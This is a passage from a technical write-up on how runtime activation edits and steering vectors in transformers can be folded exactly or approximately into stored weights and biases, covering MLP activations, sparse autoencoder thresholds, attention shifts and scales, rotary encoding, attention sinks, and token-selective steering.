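φ(z + v) = bφ(z) + d for every z.

When z is very negative, all three functions are zero or close to it, so d must be 0. When z is large and positive, each function is nearly equal to its input, so z + v must equal bz for all large z. That requires b = 1 and v = 0, which contradicts the assumption. Even for a small shift, the change is roughly φ'(z)v, which varies from token to token.

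The product in a gated MLP also blocks shifts. Adding v to the up branch adds silu(W_gate x) ⊙ v to the hidden units, and this term changes from token to token with the gate's value.

Each shift therefore has to go into the bias on its own side of the activation function, which is b_up for the pre-activation and b_down for the hidden units. Llama-type models have neither bias, so folding a pre-activation shift exactly into the projection next to the edit requires adding a bias to W_up, or to W_gate if the edit acts there.

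### Shifts that stay in ReLU's linear range

ReLU is the identity for positive inputs, which allows a conditional exception:

ReLU(z − c) = ReLU(z) − c whenever z ≥ c ≥ 0.

With c = 2, a pre-activation of 5 gives 3 on both sides. A pre-activation of 1 gives 0 on the left and −1 on the right.

Nagel and colleagues use the exception to repair a side effect of their rescaling. Dividing a channel by a factor below 1 enlarges its bias, which can stretch the range of the activations and make them harder to quantize. They move part of the bias into the next layer:

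b_1' = b_1 − c and b_2' = b_2 + W_2 c.

To choose c without any data, they use the batch normalization that came before the ReLU. Its learned shift β and scale γ give the mean and standard deviation of each channel's pre-activation, and they set

c = max(0, β − 3γ).

A channel with β = 5 and γ = 1 gets c = 2. If the pre-activations follow a normal distribution, 99.865% of them lie above a positive c chosen this way, and the identity holds for those. For the rest, the new network sets the hidden unit to c when its true value is between 0 and c, so the error is at most c.

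That percentage applies to one value at a time. If a layer had 100 such channels with independent values, at least one would break the identity for about one input in eight. The fold is therefore approximate, but little accuracy was lost at full precision. MobileNetV2's accuracy fell from 71.70% to 71.57% at full precision and rose from 69.91% to 70.92% at 8 bits.

*A Data and Compute Efficient Design for Limited-Resources Deep Learning* (2020) uses the same step, which it describes as requiring inputs to be concentrated in ReLU's positive range. A unit that is off for many inputs doesn't meet this requirement, because its pre-activation is often below any positive c.

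### Activation functions with a stored threshold

Nagel and colleagues show that a scale can pass through any piecewise-linear activation function, even one with corners away from zero, if the corners move too. MobileNetV2 originally used ReLU6, which caps its output at 6, so dividing a channel by s would require a cap of 6/s for that channel. They avoided separate caps by switching to ordinary ReLU, which changed full-precision accuracy only from 71.72% to 71.70%. Standard versions of GELU and SiLU have no stored number that sets the width of their curve, so they can't be adjusted this way.

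Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, rescale a stored threshold in published models. They trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on the activations of Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that people can interpret the directions. The weights in that sum are its latents, and Gemma Scope computes them with an activation function called JumpReLU:

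JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Each latent has its own positive threshold θ.

During training, the software divides every activation by a constant C, chosen so that the mean squared length of the activations is 1. It also subtracts the decoder's bias before encoding. For a raw activation x, the autoencoder computes

```
f = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc (x/C − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = C (W_dec f + b_dec)
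```

where f holds the latents and x̂ is the reconstruction. After training, Lieberum and colleagues fold both steps into the parameters:

```
b_enc' = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec
b_dec' = C b_dec
θ'     = C θ
```

The published autoencoder then works directly on raw activations:

```
f' = JumpReLU_θ'(W_enc x + b_enc')
x̂  = W_dec f' + b_dec'
```

The matrices W_enc and W_dec stay the same. The new pre-activation is exactly C times the old one, and since the threshold is also C times larger, the same latents pass it:

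JumpReLU_{Cθ}(Cz) = C · JumpReLU_θ(z) for C > 0.

This works because C is one constant for the whole dataset, unlike RMSNorm's divisor.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens if the threshold stays at its old value. Let C = 10, W_enc = W_dec = 1, b_dec = 0.1, b_enc = 0.05 and θ = 0.3. The formulas give b_enc' = −0.5, b_dec' = 1 and θ' = 3.

| | x = 5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pre-activation | 0.45 | 0.15 |
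| Original latent | 0.45 | 0 |
| Original reconstruction | 5.5 | 1 |
| Folded pre-activation | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Folded latent, threshold 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Folded reconstruction | 5.5 | 1 |
| Reconstruction with the old threshold, 0.3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

With the old threshold, the latent switches on for x = 2 when it should stay off. A test on x = 5 alone would miss the mistake.

The reconstructions match, but the published latents are C times as large as those in the training formula, although the paper uses f for both. Dividing W_enc by C and multiplying W_dec by C would keep the latents the same, but the columns of W_dec would then no longer have the length of 1 that training enforced. Anyone who applies a cutoff or a steering strength from the training scale to the published latents has to multiply it by C.

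## Edits inside attention

Attention has its own nonlinear step, the softmax, which turns a query's scores into weights. Unlike GELU or SiLU, it acts on a whole row of numbers at once. The weights sum to one and stay the same if every score rises by the same amount. These two properties determine the effect of most shifts inside attention.

Write s_tj = q_t · k_j/√d_k for the score that token t gives token j, and v_j for token j's value vector. Written out in full, the softmax is

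A_tj = exp(s_tj) / (sum over i ≤ t of exp(s_ti)),

and the head's output o_t is the sum of A_tj v_j over j ≤ t. An edit made directly to the queries, keys or values folds into the projection that produced them, by the same rules as for any other linear layer. But that projection may have no bias slot, or several heads may share it, so it helps to know where else the edit can go.

### Value shifts

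Adding a vector c to every value gives

sum over j of A_tj (v_j + c) = o_t + c × (sum over j of A_tj) = o_t + c.

Suppose a token attends to two tokens with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their values are (2, 0) and (0, 4). The head's output is (1.4, 1.2). Adding c = (1, −1) to each value gives (3, −1) and (1, 3), and the output becomes (2.4, 0.2), which is the old output plus c. The output would shift by exactly c for any pair of weights that sum to one.

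The shift can therefore go into the value bias, as b_V + c, or into the output bias, as b_O + W_O^k c, where W_O^k is head k's slice of W_O. GPT-2 has biases on its query, key and value projections (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, 2026). A Llama-type model has neither a value bias nor an output bias, so one must be added. Putting the shift in b_O is exact even in a model that normalizes the attention output, because both the edit and the bias come before the norm.

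The output bias is the better choice when query heads share values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads use the same keys and values, so a change to b_V affects all of those heads. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, describes 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer. To shift just one of the 64, the edit has to be multiplied by that head's slice of W_O and added to the output bias, as with the head shifts in Inference-Time Intervention.

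Ordinary steering vectors also seem to act on attention mainly through the values. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced the effect of refusal steering through three models and found that the most important connections led mostly into values, MLPs and the output matrix, and almost never into queries or keys. On the value path, each head adds a vector whose direction depends only on the steering vector and the weights, but whose size varies with the norm's divisor. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues likewise found that a trained vector worked as well after attention as before it.

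### Learned sinks

Some recent models break the rule that the weights sum to one. Each head has a learned number z, called a sink, and exp(z) joins the denominator:

A_tj = exp(s_tj) / (exp(z) + sum over i ≤ t of exp(s_ti)).

The sink takes a share p_t of the attention weight but has no value vector, so a head can output almost nothing when no token is relevant. With the sink, a value shift of c adds (1 − p_t)c to the head's output. In the example below, z = 0, and the two tokens would have weights 0.7 and 0.3 without the sink.

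| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| exp(s) for the two tokens it attends to | 2.8 and 1.2 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Share taken by the sink | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Remaining weights | 0.56 and 0.24 | 0.35 and 0.15 |
| What a value shift c adds to the output | 0.8c | 0.5c |

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a head with a sink equals an ordinary head multiplied by a gate,

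1 − p_t = σ(log(sum over i of exp(s_ti)) − z),

where σ is the logistic function. The gate depends on the token's scores, so no constant in b_O reproduces a value shift. The value bias still does, because a vector stored there passes through the same gate as the runtime edit. For a shift on the head's output the situation is reversed, and only b_O works.

The exception covers several important open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a sink in every head, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adopts the same design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *InfiX-V1* (2026) also add a learned sink to each head. Sinks are attractive because they help models in which many layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens. With sinks, MiMo models of this kind matched or beat versions with full attention in every layer, although *InfiX-V1* reports that a sink alone did not close the gap with full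 attention.

"Attention sink" also refers to the large weight that many heads in ordinary models put on the first token of the text. This kind of sink causes no trouble here, because the first token's value vector receives the shift like any other and the weights still sum to one. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) observes first-token sinks in gpt-oss too, alongside the learned ones.

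The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes an older design in which each head has a learned key k' and value v'. If an edit adds c to the tokens' values but not to v', the output again moves by less than c. Adding c to both b_V and v' moves it by the full c.

Gated attention has a similar effect because it multiplies each head's output by a gate computed from the current token before W_O, so the size of a value shift reaching W_O varies by token. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 16 gated attention layers in Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026. The other 48 layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which have no softmax over tokens, so the results for value and key shifts do not apply to them.

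### Key shifts

If c is added to every key instead, the scores become

q_t · (k_j + c)/√d_k = s_tj + q_t · c/√d_k.

The extra term depends on the query but not on j, so it changes every score in the row by the same amount, and the softmax cancels it. Folding a key shift in an ordinary head without rotary encoding therefore only requires deleting the edit.

In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023), Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür derived this result for the key bias and tested it on the base and large versions of RoBERTa and BART. They set all of a model's query, key or value biases to 0, 1, 10 or random numbers between −5 and 5, then ran the first 100 sentences of Wikipedia's article on machine learning through the model. Changing the key biases altered no entry of the final hidden states by more than 10⁻⁴, while changing the query or value biases altered some entries by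 between 0.1 and 100, depending on the model and the numbers used.

They also put random biases into RoBERTa-large models trained for three classification tasks.

| Task | Original accuracy (%) | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.44 | 96.44 | 70.07 | 49.08 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 90.60 | 90.60 | 41.01 | 31.82 |
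| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.14 | 92.14 | 64.34 | 36.82 |

The tiny differences in the hidden states come from rounding. The softmax of (0.1, 0.2) should equal that of (5.1, 5.2), but PyTorch's results differ by about 10⁻⁹, and these errors build up over many layers.

Key biases don't help during training either. GPT-2 trained from scratch reached a test loss of 2.9251 with them and 2.9250 without. BitFit is a method that trains only a model's biases. When it was used on BART-large, freezing the key biases cut the trained parameters by 11.1% and made no significant difference to the quality of the model's summaries.

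With a learned sink, a key shift no longer cancels, because it changes the scores but not z. *Heads of Security* (2026) points this out for gpt-oss. For token A in the earlier table, raising both scores by log 2 doubles their exponentials to 5.6 and 2.4, which lowers the sink's share from 0.2 to 0.11. The two tokens keep their 7:3 ratio, but the head's output grows, so the shift has to be folded into the key bias.

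### Rotary position encoding

RoBERTa and BART mark positions by adding a vector to each token's embedding. According to Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, language models have since moved to rotary encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With R_t for the rotation at position t, the score before division by √d_k is

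(R_t q_t) · (R_j k_j) = q_tᵀ R_{j−t} k_j,

which depends only on the distance between the tokens. A shift c added to the keys before the rotation contributes q_tᵀ R_{j−t} c. This term does depend on j, so the softmax no longer cancels it. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives the same leftover term for a key bias in a model that handles images and text.

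Suppose a head has one rotary pair that turns by 90° per position, and q_t = c = (1, 0). The example leaves out √d_k and assumes all the original scores are equal.

| | Same token | One position back | Two positions back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between positions | 0° | 90° | 180° |
| Added to the score | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weight before the shift | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weight after the shift | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

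In a rotary model, adding the same vector to every key before the rotation can make a head favour nearby tokens. The key bias is therefore not redundant, and the added vector folds exactly into it. If the model has no key biases, folding in the vector requires a new bias parameter.

A shift added after the rotation instead contributes (R_t q_t) · c to every score in the row, which cancels as before. But if the model has a sink, the shift changes the sink's share, and the key bias can't reproduce the shift because the model would rotate the bias along with the key.

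### Query shifts

Shifting the queries by c adds c · k_j to the score for each key k_j (before division by √d_k). This term differs between keys, so the attention weights change whether or not the model uses rotary encoding. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on a steering method that edits queries and values separately, proves that adding a steering vector to all keys leaves attention unchanged, while adding one to all queries moves attention towards tokens whose keys have a larger inner product with it. In a rotary model, the result for keys holds only if the vector is added after the rotation.

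In general, the shift can be folded only into the query bias. Changing the key projection by ΔW_K would add q_t · (ΔW_K x_j), which varies with the query, whereas c · k_j does not. The two terms could be equal only if some fixed weighted sum of the query's coordinates were the same for every token.

A query shift c folds into b_Q if it is added before the rotation. Adding c after the rotation is equivalent to adding R_{−t}c before it, and that vector differs at every position t, so the shift does not fold into a fixed bias. Runtime code that "adds c to the queries" may do so at either point, so the order of operations determines whether the edit folds.

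Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, add a trained vector d_Q to every query of selected heads and another, d_K, to every key. Multiplying out the score at strength α gives

(q_t + αd_Q) · (k_j + αd_K) = q_t · k_j + αd_Q · k_j + (αq_t · d_K + α²d_Q · d_K).

The bracketed part is the same for every j, so only d_Q has an effect in the formula as written. The experiments use Llama-3.2-3B, which has rotary encoding, so d_K also matters if the code adds it before the rotation. In that case, the two vectors fold into new query and key biases, as long as heads that share a key also share d_K.

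In a test with 20 documents, only one of which held the answer, these vectors raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%. Directly steering the attention of 20 heads to the document with the answer raised accuracy to 91.6%. That intervention targets chosen tokens and requires knowing where the answer is, so it isn't a fixed edit and cannot be folded into the weights and biases.

### Scales on values, keys and queries

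A scale on the values passes straight through attention:

sum over j of A_tj (s ⊙ v_j) = s ⊙ o_t.

A fixed scale on a head's values can be folded into the rows of W_V and the entries of b_V, as for the value vectors of (IA)³, or into the columns of W_O^k. If heads share values, a scale meant for one head has to go into W_O^k. Neither method requires the attention weights to sum to one, so attention sinks make no difference.

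A scale on the queries, made before any rotation, folds into the rows of W_Q and the entries of b_Q. Without rotary encoding it can also move to the keys, because

(s ⊙ q_t) · k_j = q_t · (s ⊙ k_j).

Moving the scale from the query to the key is useful only for leaving W_Q unchanged. With rotary encoding, there is a rotation between the query and the key, so the scale has to be moved past it. The next example has one rotary pair with q = (1, 1), k = (1, 0) and scale s = (2, 1).

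| Angle between positions | Score with the scale on the query | Score with the scale on the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 1) · (1, 0) = 2 | (1, 1) · (2, 0) = 2 |
| 90° | (2, 1) · (0, 1) = 1 | (1, 1) · (0, 2) = 2 |

The two versions agree when a token attends to itself and disagree when it attends to a token one position away. A scale of (2, 2) would give the same score in both versions at every distance, because multiplying both coordinates of a pair by the same number commutes with rotating the pair. Some implementations pair neighbouring coordinates, and others pair coordinate i with coordinate i + d_k/2.

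Li and colleagues prove that the scale must be constant on each rotary pair if W_Q and W_K have full rank and the text is long enough for the pair to turn by something other than a multiple of 180°. No choice of key matrix avoids this requirement. In a numerical check, they tried to move a query scale that broke it onto W_K, and the least-squares fit left a residual of 7.6%. The size of the residual depends on the weights and scale they used, but it is far too large to be rounding error. Their rewrites that met the conditions agreed to about 10⁻¹⁵.

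If several query heads share the same W_K, a scale must also be the same for all of them before it can move from the queries into W_K. This affects most current models. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 96 of 138 listed architectures with grouped-query attention or a close relative. Moving a scale from shared keys to queries is easier, because the fold can copy it into W_Q for every head in the group, subject only to the condition on rotary pairs.

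Scales applied after the rotation are also restricted. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) notes that after a linear map is applied to rotary-encoded vectors, attention scores generally no longer depend on position only through the distance between tokens. The stored projections can't produce scores that depend on position in any other way, so a scale applied after the rotation folds into W_Q or W_K only if it is the same for both coordinates of each rotated pair.

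### Query and key norms

Several recent models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, normalize each query and key after its projection. *DeepSeek-V4* does so to keep the scores from growing too large. With RMSNorm, a query becomes

q̂_t = γ_q ⊙ q_t/RMS(q_t),

and the model rotates it afterwards. A query edit can now sit in three places.

| Place of the edit | Where a shift c goes | Where a scale s goes |
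|---|---|---|
| Before the norm | b_Q becomes b_Q + c | rows of W_Q and entries of b_Q |
| Between the norm and the rotation | a new bias after the norm | γ_q becomes s ⊙ γ_q |
| After the rotation | no fixed parameter | γ_q, if s is constant on each rotary pair |

A shift in the middle row needs a new bias for the same reason as a shift after an output norm.

A constant shift added to the keys before the norm no longer cancels in the softmax, even without rotary encoding. If the gain is one, the keys (3, 4) and (0, 1) normalize to (0.85, 1.13) and (0, 1.41). A query (0, 1) gives them scores of 1.13 and 1.41, and so attention weights of 0.43 and 0.57 (again leaving out √d_k). Adding c = (1, 0) to both keys before the norm makes them both (1, 1) after it, so the attention weights become equal. This shift folds into the key bias but can't be dropped. A key shift added after both the norm and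 the rotation still cancels, unless the head has a sink.

Moving a query scale to the keys now means moving it from the query gain γ_q to the key gain γ_k, with the same condition on rotary pairs. A scale applied before the query norm generally can't be moved, because it changes the norm's divisor.

The norm also removes a convenient way to sharpen one head's attention. Doubling the head's rows of W_Q and its entries of b_Q would normally double all its scores, but the norm divides that factor out, apart from the effect of ε. The factor has to go into the gain instead, and in Qwen3 all the heads in a layer share one γ_q. Sharpening a single head this way would need a separate gain for that head, which the architecture doesn't have.

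Values normally have no norm, so their rules stay the same. *DeepSeek-V4* is an exception because one stored vector serves as both key and value. The model normalizes this vector, rotates its last 64 coordinates, and rotates the same coordinates of the head's output back by the query's position. Suppose an edit adds c to each normalized vector before the rotation. As a key, c changes the scores. As a value, it contributes (1 − p_t)c in the unrotated coordinates, because of the sink, and in the last 64 it contributes

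sum over j of A_tj R_{j−t} c,

which depends on where the head is attending. No constant in the output bias could reproduce this edit, and the exact fold needs a new bias between the norm and the rotation.

### Scaling or silencing one head

A change to a whole head's output is much simpler, because it comes after the softmax, the rotation and the norms. To multiply head k by a number α, replace

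W_O^k with αW_O^k

and leave b_O and the other slices alone. Setting α = 0 silences the head. For example, with W_O^k = [1 2; 0 1] and o_t^k = (3, 1), the head writes (5, 1). Halving the head's output at runtime gives W_O^k(1.5, 0.5) = (2.5, 0.5), and so does the halved slice [0.5 1; 0 0.5] applied to (3, 1).

*Bias A-head?* (2023) silences attention heads to reduce gender bias. It scores every head in BERT-base and GPT-2 small, which have 144 heads each, for its contribution to stereotyped associations. Most heads score close to zero, and a few score much higher. Masking a few of the most biased heads reduced the measured bias without harming the models' general language ability. The masking happens at runtime, but zeroing the heads' slices of W_O has exactly the same effect. In BERT-base, each slice has 768 rows and 64 columns, so silencing a head sets 49,152 weights to zero.

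Some researchers replace a head's output with its average μ over a sample of text rather than with zero, so that later layers still receive a typical input. This edit is also fixed, and folding it in sets W_O^k to zero and adds the original W_O^k μ to the output bias. Llama-type models have no output bias, so one has to be added.

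## Fixed approximations to edits that do not fold exactly

Replacing a head's output with its average folds exactly because the average is the same vector at every token. Many steering methods act only on chosen tokens or add an amount that changes from token to token. Stored parameters can only approximate these edits, with an error that depends on how much the edit varies.

### Edits at selected tokens

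A folded shift applies to every token in the prompt and the answer, including the first. Runtime code can apply the shift to only some tokens. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four common choices: all tokens, all prompt tokens, the last prompt token only, and all generated tokens. A fold matches only the all-token version.

The choice also affects tokens that the code does not edit, because each token attends to the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, known as the key-value cache. If steering starts with the answer, the cache for the prompt is the same as in the original model. In a folded model, the prompt's hidden states contain the shift, so every layer above the edit stores different keys and values for the prompt, which affects every later token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses this effect to steer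 the model. It edits the cache once at chosen tokens, and the model then generates the rest of the answer with ordinary forward passes.

Suppose the shift adds c to each edited token's value vector in some head, and the current token puts 80% of its attention on the prompt and 20% on the answer so far. Steering only the answer adds 0.2c to the head's output, while the folded model adds c. The gap is largest at the start of an answer, when there is little to attend to except the prompt.

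Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give a general rule for trading positions against strength. Steering a set of positions at strength λ has about the same effect on a head as steering one of them at strength

β = λ × (total attention on the set) / (attention on that one position).

A test on OLMo 3 7B compared steering 128 positions at strength 0.1 with steering a single position. Among the strengths tested, the predicted β gave the smallest average difference in the attention output. But β depends on the attention weights, which differ between heads and tokens, so no single strength makes a folded edit equivalent to a selective one.

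The rule is exact for the values if the shift leaves the attention weights unchanged. Assuming that they don't change seems a reasonable approximation for refusal steering. When *What Drives Representation Steering?* froze the attention weights as they were without steering, steering worked almost as well. Freezing the values weakened steering much more, and 73.4% of that loss came from the steering vector's direct contribution to the values. Editing the keys directly is more likely to make the output incoherent. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) first added vectors to both the stored keys and the stored values, but only 27% of the outputs were coherent at strength 1, so the final method changes only the values.

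Inference-Time Intervention exists in both folded and runtime versions. The folded LLaMA-2 checkpoint holds the edit in its biases, so it edits the prompt too. The Hugging Face repository *zhengxuanzenwu/intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B* stores a runtime version as 14 files, one for the attention output of each edited layer between 6 and 31. The file names refer to token positions, so the loading code can apply each vector at selected positions. If it edits only the newest token at each generation step, almost the whole prompt is processed as in the original model. The two versions then store different keys and values for the prompt from layer 7 upwards, even if their vectors are identical.

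A shift applied only to generated tokens can still run without steering code if the software can switch parameters partway through. The software processes the prompt with the original biases and generates the answer with the folded ones. This is exact because a token's stored keys and values never depend on later tokens. The two sets of parameters differ only in a few bias vectors, but an ordinary model file holds only one set.

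### How much the choice of tokens matters

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* increased the strength of steering vectors until most outputs became corrupted. The strength at which this happened depended heavily on which tokens received the vector.

| Tokens steered | Limit for Gemma-2B-IT | Limit for LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
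| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |

Someone who tunes a vector on generated tokens might choose a strength of 20, which is well within the limit for those tokens, but folding the vector into a bias at that strength would break the model. The test outputs were at most 32 tokens long, so the limit for generated tokens could be lower in longer answers.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering reduces a model's accuracy. They trained steering vectors to make a model bring up an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, then gave the steered model school-level word problems. One set of vectors acted on all tokens and another on only four prompt tokens.

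| Accuracy on word problems (%) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Vector at all tokens | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Part of the loss is a tradeoff for stronger steering. On the two Gemma models, the all-token vectors got higher steering scores on these problems (0.66 and 0.64 out of 2) than the four-token vectors (0.36 and 0.49). But on Qwen2.5-32B, the four-token vector was better at both tasks and scored 1.04 against 0.75.

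Bao and colleagues trained each vector for the positions where it would act and found that the best directions for the two cases differ. A vector meant for folding should therefore be trained and tuned with the edit applied at every token.

Steering every token often seems unnecessary. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered a random subset of tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering half of them kept over 95% of the full reduction in toxic language. Steering towards fear or sadness required more tokens, and steering 70% of them gave over 75% of the full effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the text became less fluent and more repetitive as the share of steered tokens rose. The method also restores each hidden state's original length and clamps large activations, so even when it steers every token, the edit is not a constant shift that could be folded into a bias.

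Zhu and Zhu found a similar trade-off across four models and five tasks. Steering only the last prompt token, or the five tokens starting there, often kept much of the effect on behaviour and preserved more of the model's general ability. Their "full" steering also begins at the last prompt token, so it leaves most of the prompt unedited and should do less damage than a folded vector of the same strength.

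### The first token

The first token needs separate handling because its hidden state is often far larger than the others. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds this in nearly all the models it tests, whichever token comes first. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map pushes its hidden state towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies enormously. Later tokens then attend heavily to it.

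An edit near the bottom of the network can interrupt this process. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one coordinate of the first token's state in LLaMA-3.2-1B that controls it. At the coordinate's normal value of 8.81, the first token receives 89% of the attention in the next block. Lowering the coordinate as far as −2.5 changed little, but at −7.5 and below, the huge activations disappeared and the first token's share of attention fell to about 46%. A folded shift would have to lower this coordinate by more than 11 to have this effect, so a small steering vector is probably safe.

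In layers where the first token's state is huge, the norm's divisor is also huge, so an ordinary steering vector barely changes the norm's output for that token.

Editing the start of the prompt can be useful. In one of Bao and colleagues' comparisons, applying vectors at the first two and last two prompt tokens gave the best overall scores on all three models. The overall score combines the presence of the concept, fluency, and relevance to the question. On Qwen2.5-32B, this method scored 1.16 out of 2, compared with 0.93 for applying vectors at all tokens.

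### The best constant replacement

Write δ(x) for the vector that an edit adds at token x, and δ̄ for its average over a sample of tokens. For any constant c,

average of ‖δ(x) − c‖² = average of ‖δ(x) − δ̄‖² + ‖δ̄ − c‖².

The cross term vanishes because δ(x) − δ̄ averages to zero. The last term is smallest when c = δ̄, so the mean is the best constant under squared error. The remaining error is the variance of δ, summed over its coordinates. The mean is still the best choice if a fixed matrix W multiplies the result, because the same identity holds with Wδ(x) in place of δ(x).

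A simple case is an edit that adds v to a fraction p of the tokens and nothing to the rest. Its mean is pv, and using this mean in place of the edit leaves a mean squared error of p(1 − p)‖v‖². For p = 0.2, the options compare as follows.

| Constant added at every token | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20‖v‖² |
| 0.2v | 0.16‖v‖² |
| v | 0.80‖v‖² |

The best constant removes only a fifth of the error, and folding v at full strength produces four times the error of leaving the edit out. Full strength is worse than omitting the edit whenever the edit covers less than half the tokens. This calculation weights every token equally, although a model's behaviour may depend mostly on a few of them. The result is consistent with Eshraghi and colleagues' finding that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls.

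If an edit always adds the same direction v but with varying strength, δ(x) = α(x)v, the best constant approximation is v times the average strength. Its mean squared error is the variance of α times ‖v‖². If the strength is positive at half the tokens and negative at the rest, the average can be zero, in which case the best constant leaves the model unedited. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that an instruction in the prompt acts much like an edit of this form, with a different strength at each token, and criticizes steering methods that use one strength throughout.

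Since δ̄ depends on the sample, the sample should resemble the text the folded model will process, including prompts. Averaging over generated tokens alone gives the best constant for those tokens, but the folded bias will also be added at all other tokens.

### A shift seen through RMSNorm

A bias in the readers can only approximate a steering vector added before the norm. The best such bias is the mean change the vector causes in the readers' outputs.

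For a small v, a simple formula gives the change in the normalized vector. Let r be the divisor, ignore ε, and let ĥ = h/‖h‖ be the direction of the hidden state. Then

n(h + v) − n(h) ≈ (1/r)(v − (ĥᵀv)ĥ).

The norm removes the part of v along h, which only changes h's length, and divides the rest by r. The formula comes from the derivative of h/r with respect to h, and its error shrinks with the square of v's length.

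The earlier two-token example shows where it works.

| | h = (3, 4) | h = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| v = (0.1, 0), formula | (0.018, −0.014) | (0.141, 0) |
| v = (0.1, 0), exact | (0.018, −0.014) | (0.141, −0.007) |
| v = (1, 0), formula | (0.18, −0.14) | (1.41, 0) |
| v = (1, 0), exact | (0.15, −0.13) | (1.00, −0.41) |

The formula is inaccurate in the bottom right because v is as long as h there. It also predicts a change that grows without limit as v grows, but the output of a norm has a bounded length. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, as a result, increasing the strength makes the output scores stop depending on the prompt and approach those of the normalized steering vector alone.

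To get a bias for a reader with weights W, average the formula over a sample of tokens:

b' = b + W diag(γ) K v, where K is the average of (1/r)(I − ĥĥᵀ).

K does not depend on v, so one matrix per norm works for every small steering vector. For a large v, it is better to run the sample through the norm with and without v and average the exact changes. In the example with v = (1, 0), this average is (0.58, −0.27). Subtracting it from each change reduces their mean squared size from 0.61 to 0.20, so the constant captures about two thirds of it.

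Tokens with a small divisor dominate K. A first token with a huge state contributes almost nothing to K, and the resulting bias will be much too large for that token. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that the length of the hidden state varies strongly with position in the prompt and is steadier across generated tokens, so a constant should fit generated tokens better than prompt tokens.

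Because v would also travel along the skip path, the replacement needs a bias in every later reader and at the final output, and each bias has its own error. Adding one new bias to a writer is simpler and exact.

### Replacing a prompt with a weight change

Averaging can also approximate the effect of a prompt. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier theorem that, in a simplified block without normalization, changing the weights and bias can exactly make up for deleting an instruction from the prompt. The change needed is different at each token.

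The proof is short. For some token, let a be the vector that reaches the MLP without the instruction, and a + δ the vector that reaches it with the instruction. The first matrix of the MLP should produce W(a + δ), but it now receives only a. Since aᵀa/‖a‖² = 1,

(W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ).

The added matrix has rank one. The skip path is also missing δ, and adding δ to the block's output bias restores it. Both corrections depend on the token, so neither is a fixed edit.

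Mazzawi and colleagues replace the bias corrections with their mean, which is the best constant. This also gives a reason for the common practice of building steering vectors by averaging differences between activations. To replace the matrices, they look for one ΔW that minimizes the sum of ‖ΔW a_i − Wδ_i‖² over a sample of tokens. The solution is

ΔW = (sum of Wδ_i a_iᵀ) Z⁻¹, where Z is the sum of a_i a_iᵀ.

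A one-dimensional example shows the compromise. Let W = 1, and let two tokens have a = 1 and a = 2, both with δ = 2. The mean vector is 2, which is right for both. The best single weight change is (2 × 1 + 2 × 2)/(1² + 2²) = 1.2, which adds 1.2 to the first token and 2.4 to the second instead of 2 to each.

The solution is unique only if the sampled vectors a_i span the whole space. Otherwise, many matrices fit the sample equally well but give different outputs on new inputs. Mazzawi and colleagues used ten or fewer examples for most tasks, which probably contain fewer tokens than the hidden state has coordinates. They describe a penalty on large matrices that would select one solution, but set it to zero for the arithmetic, translation, capital-city and detoxification tasks.

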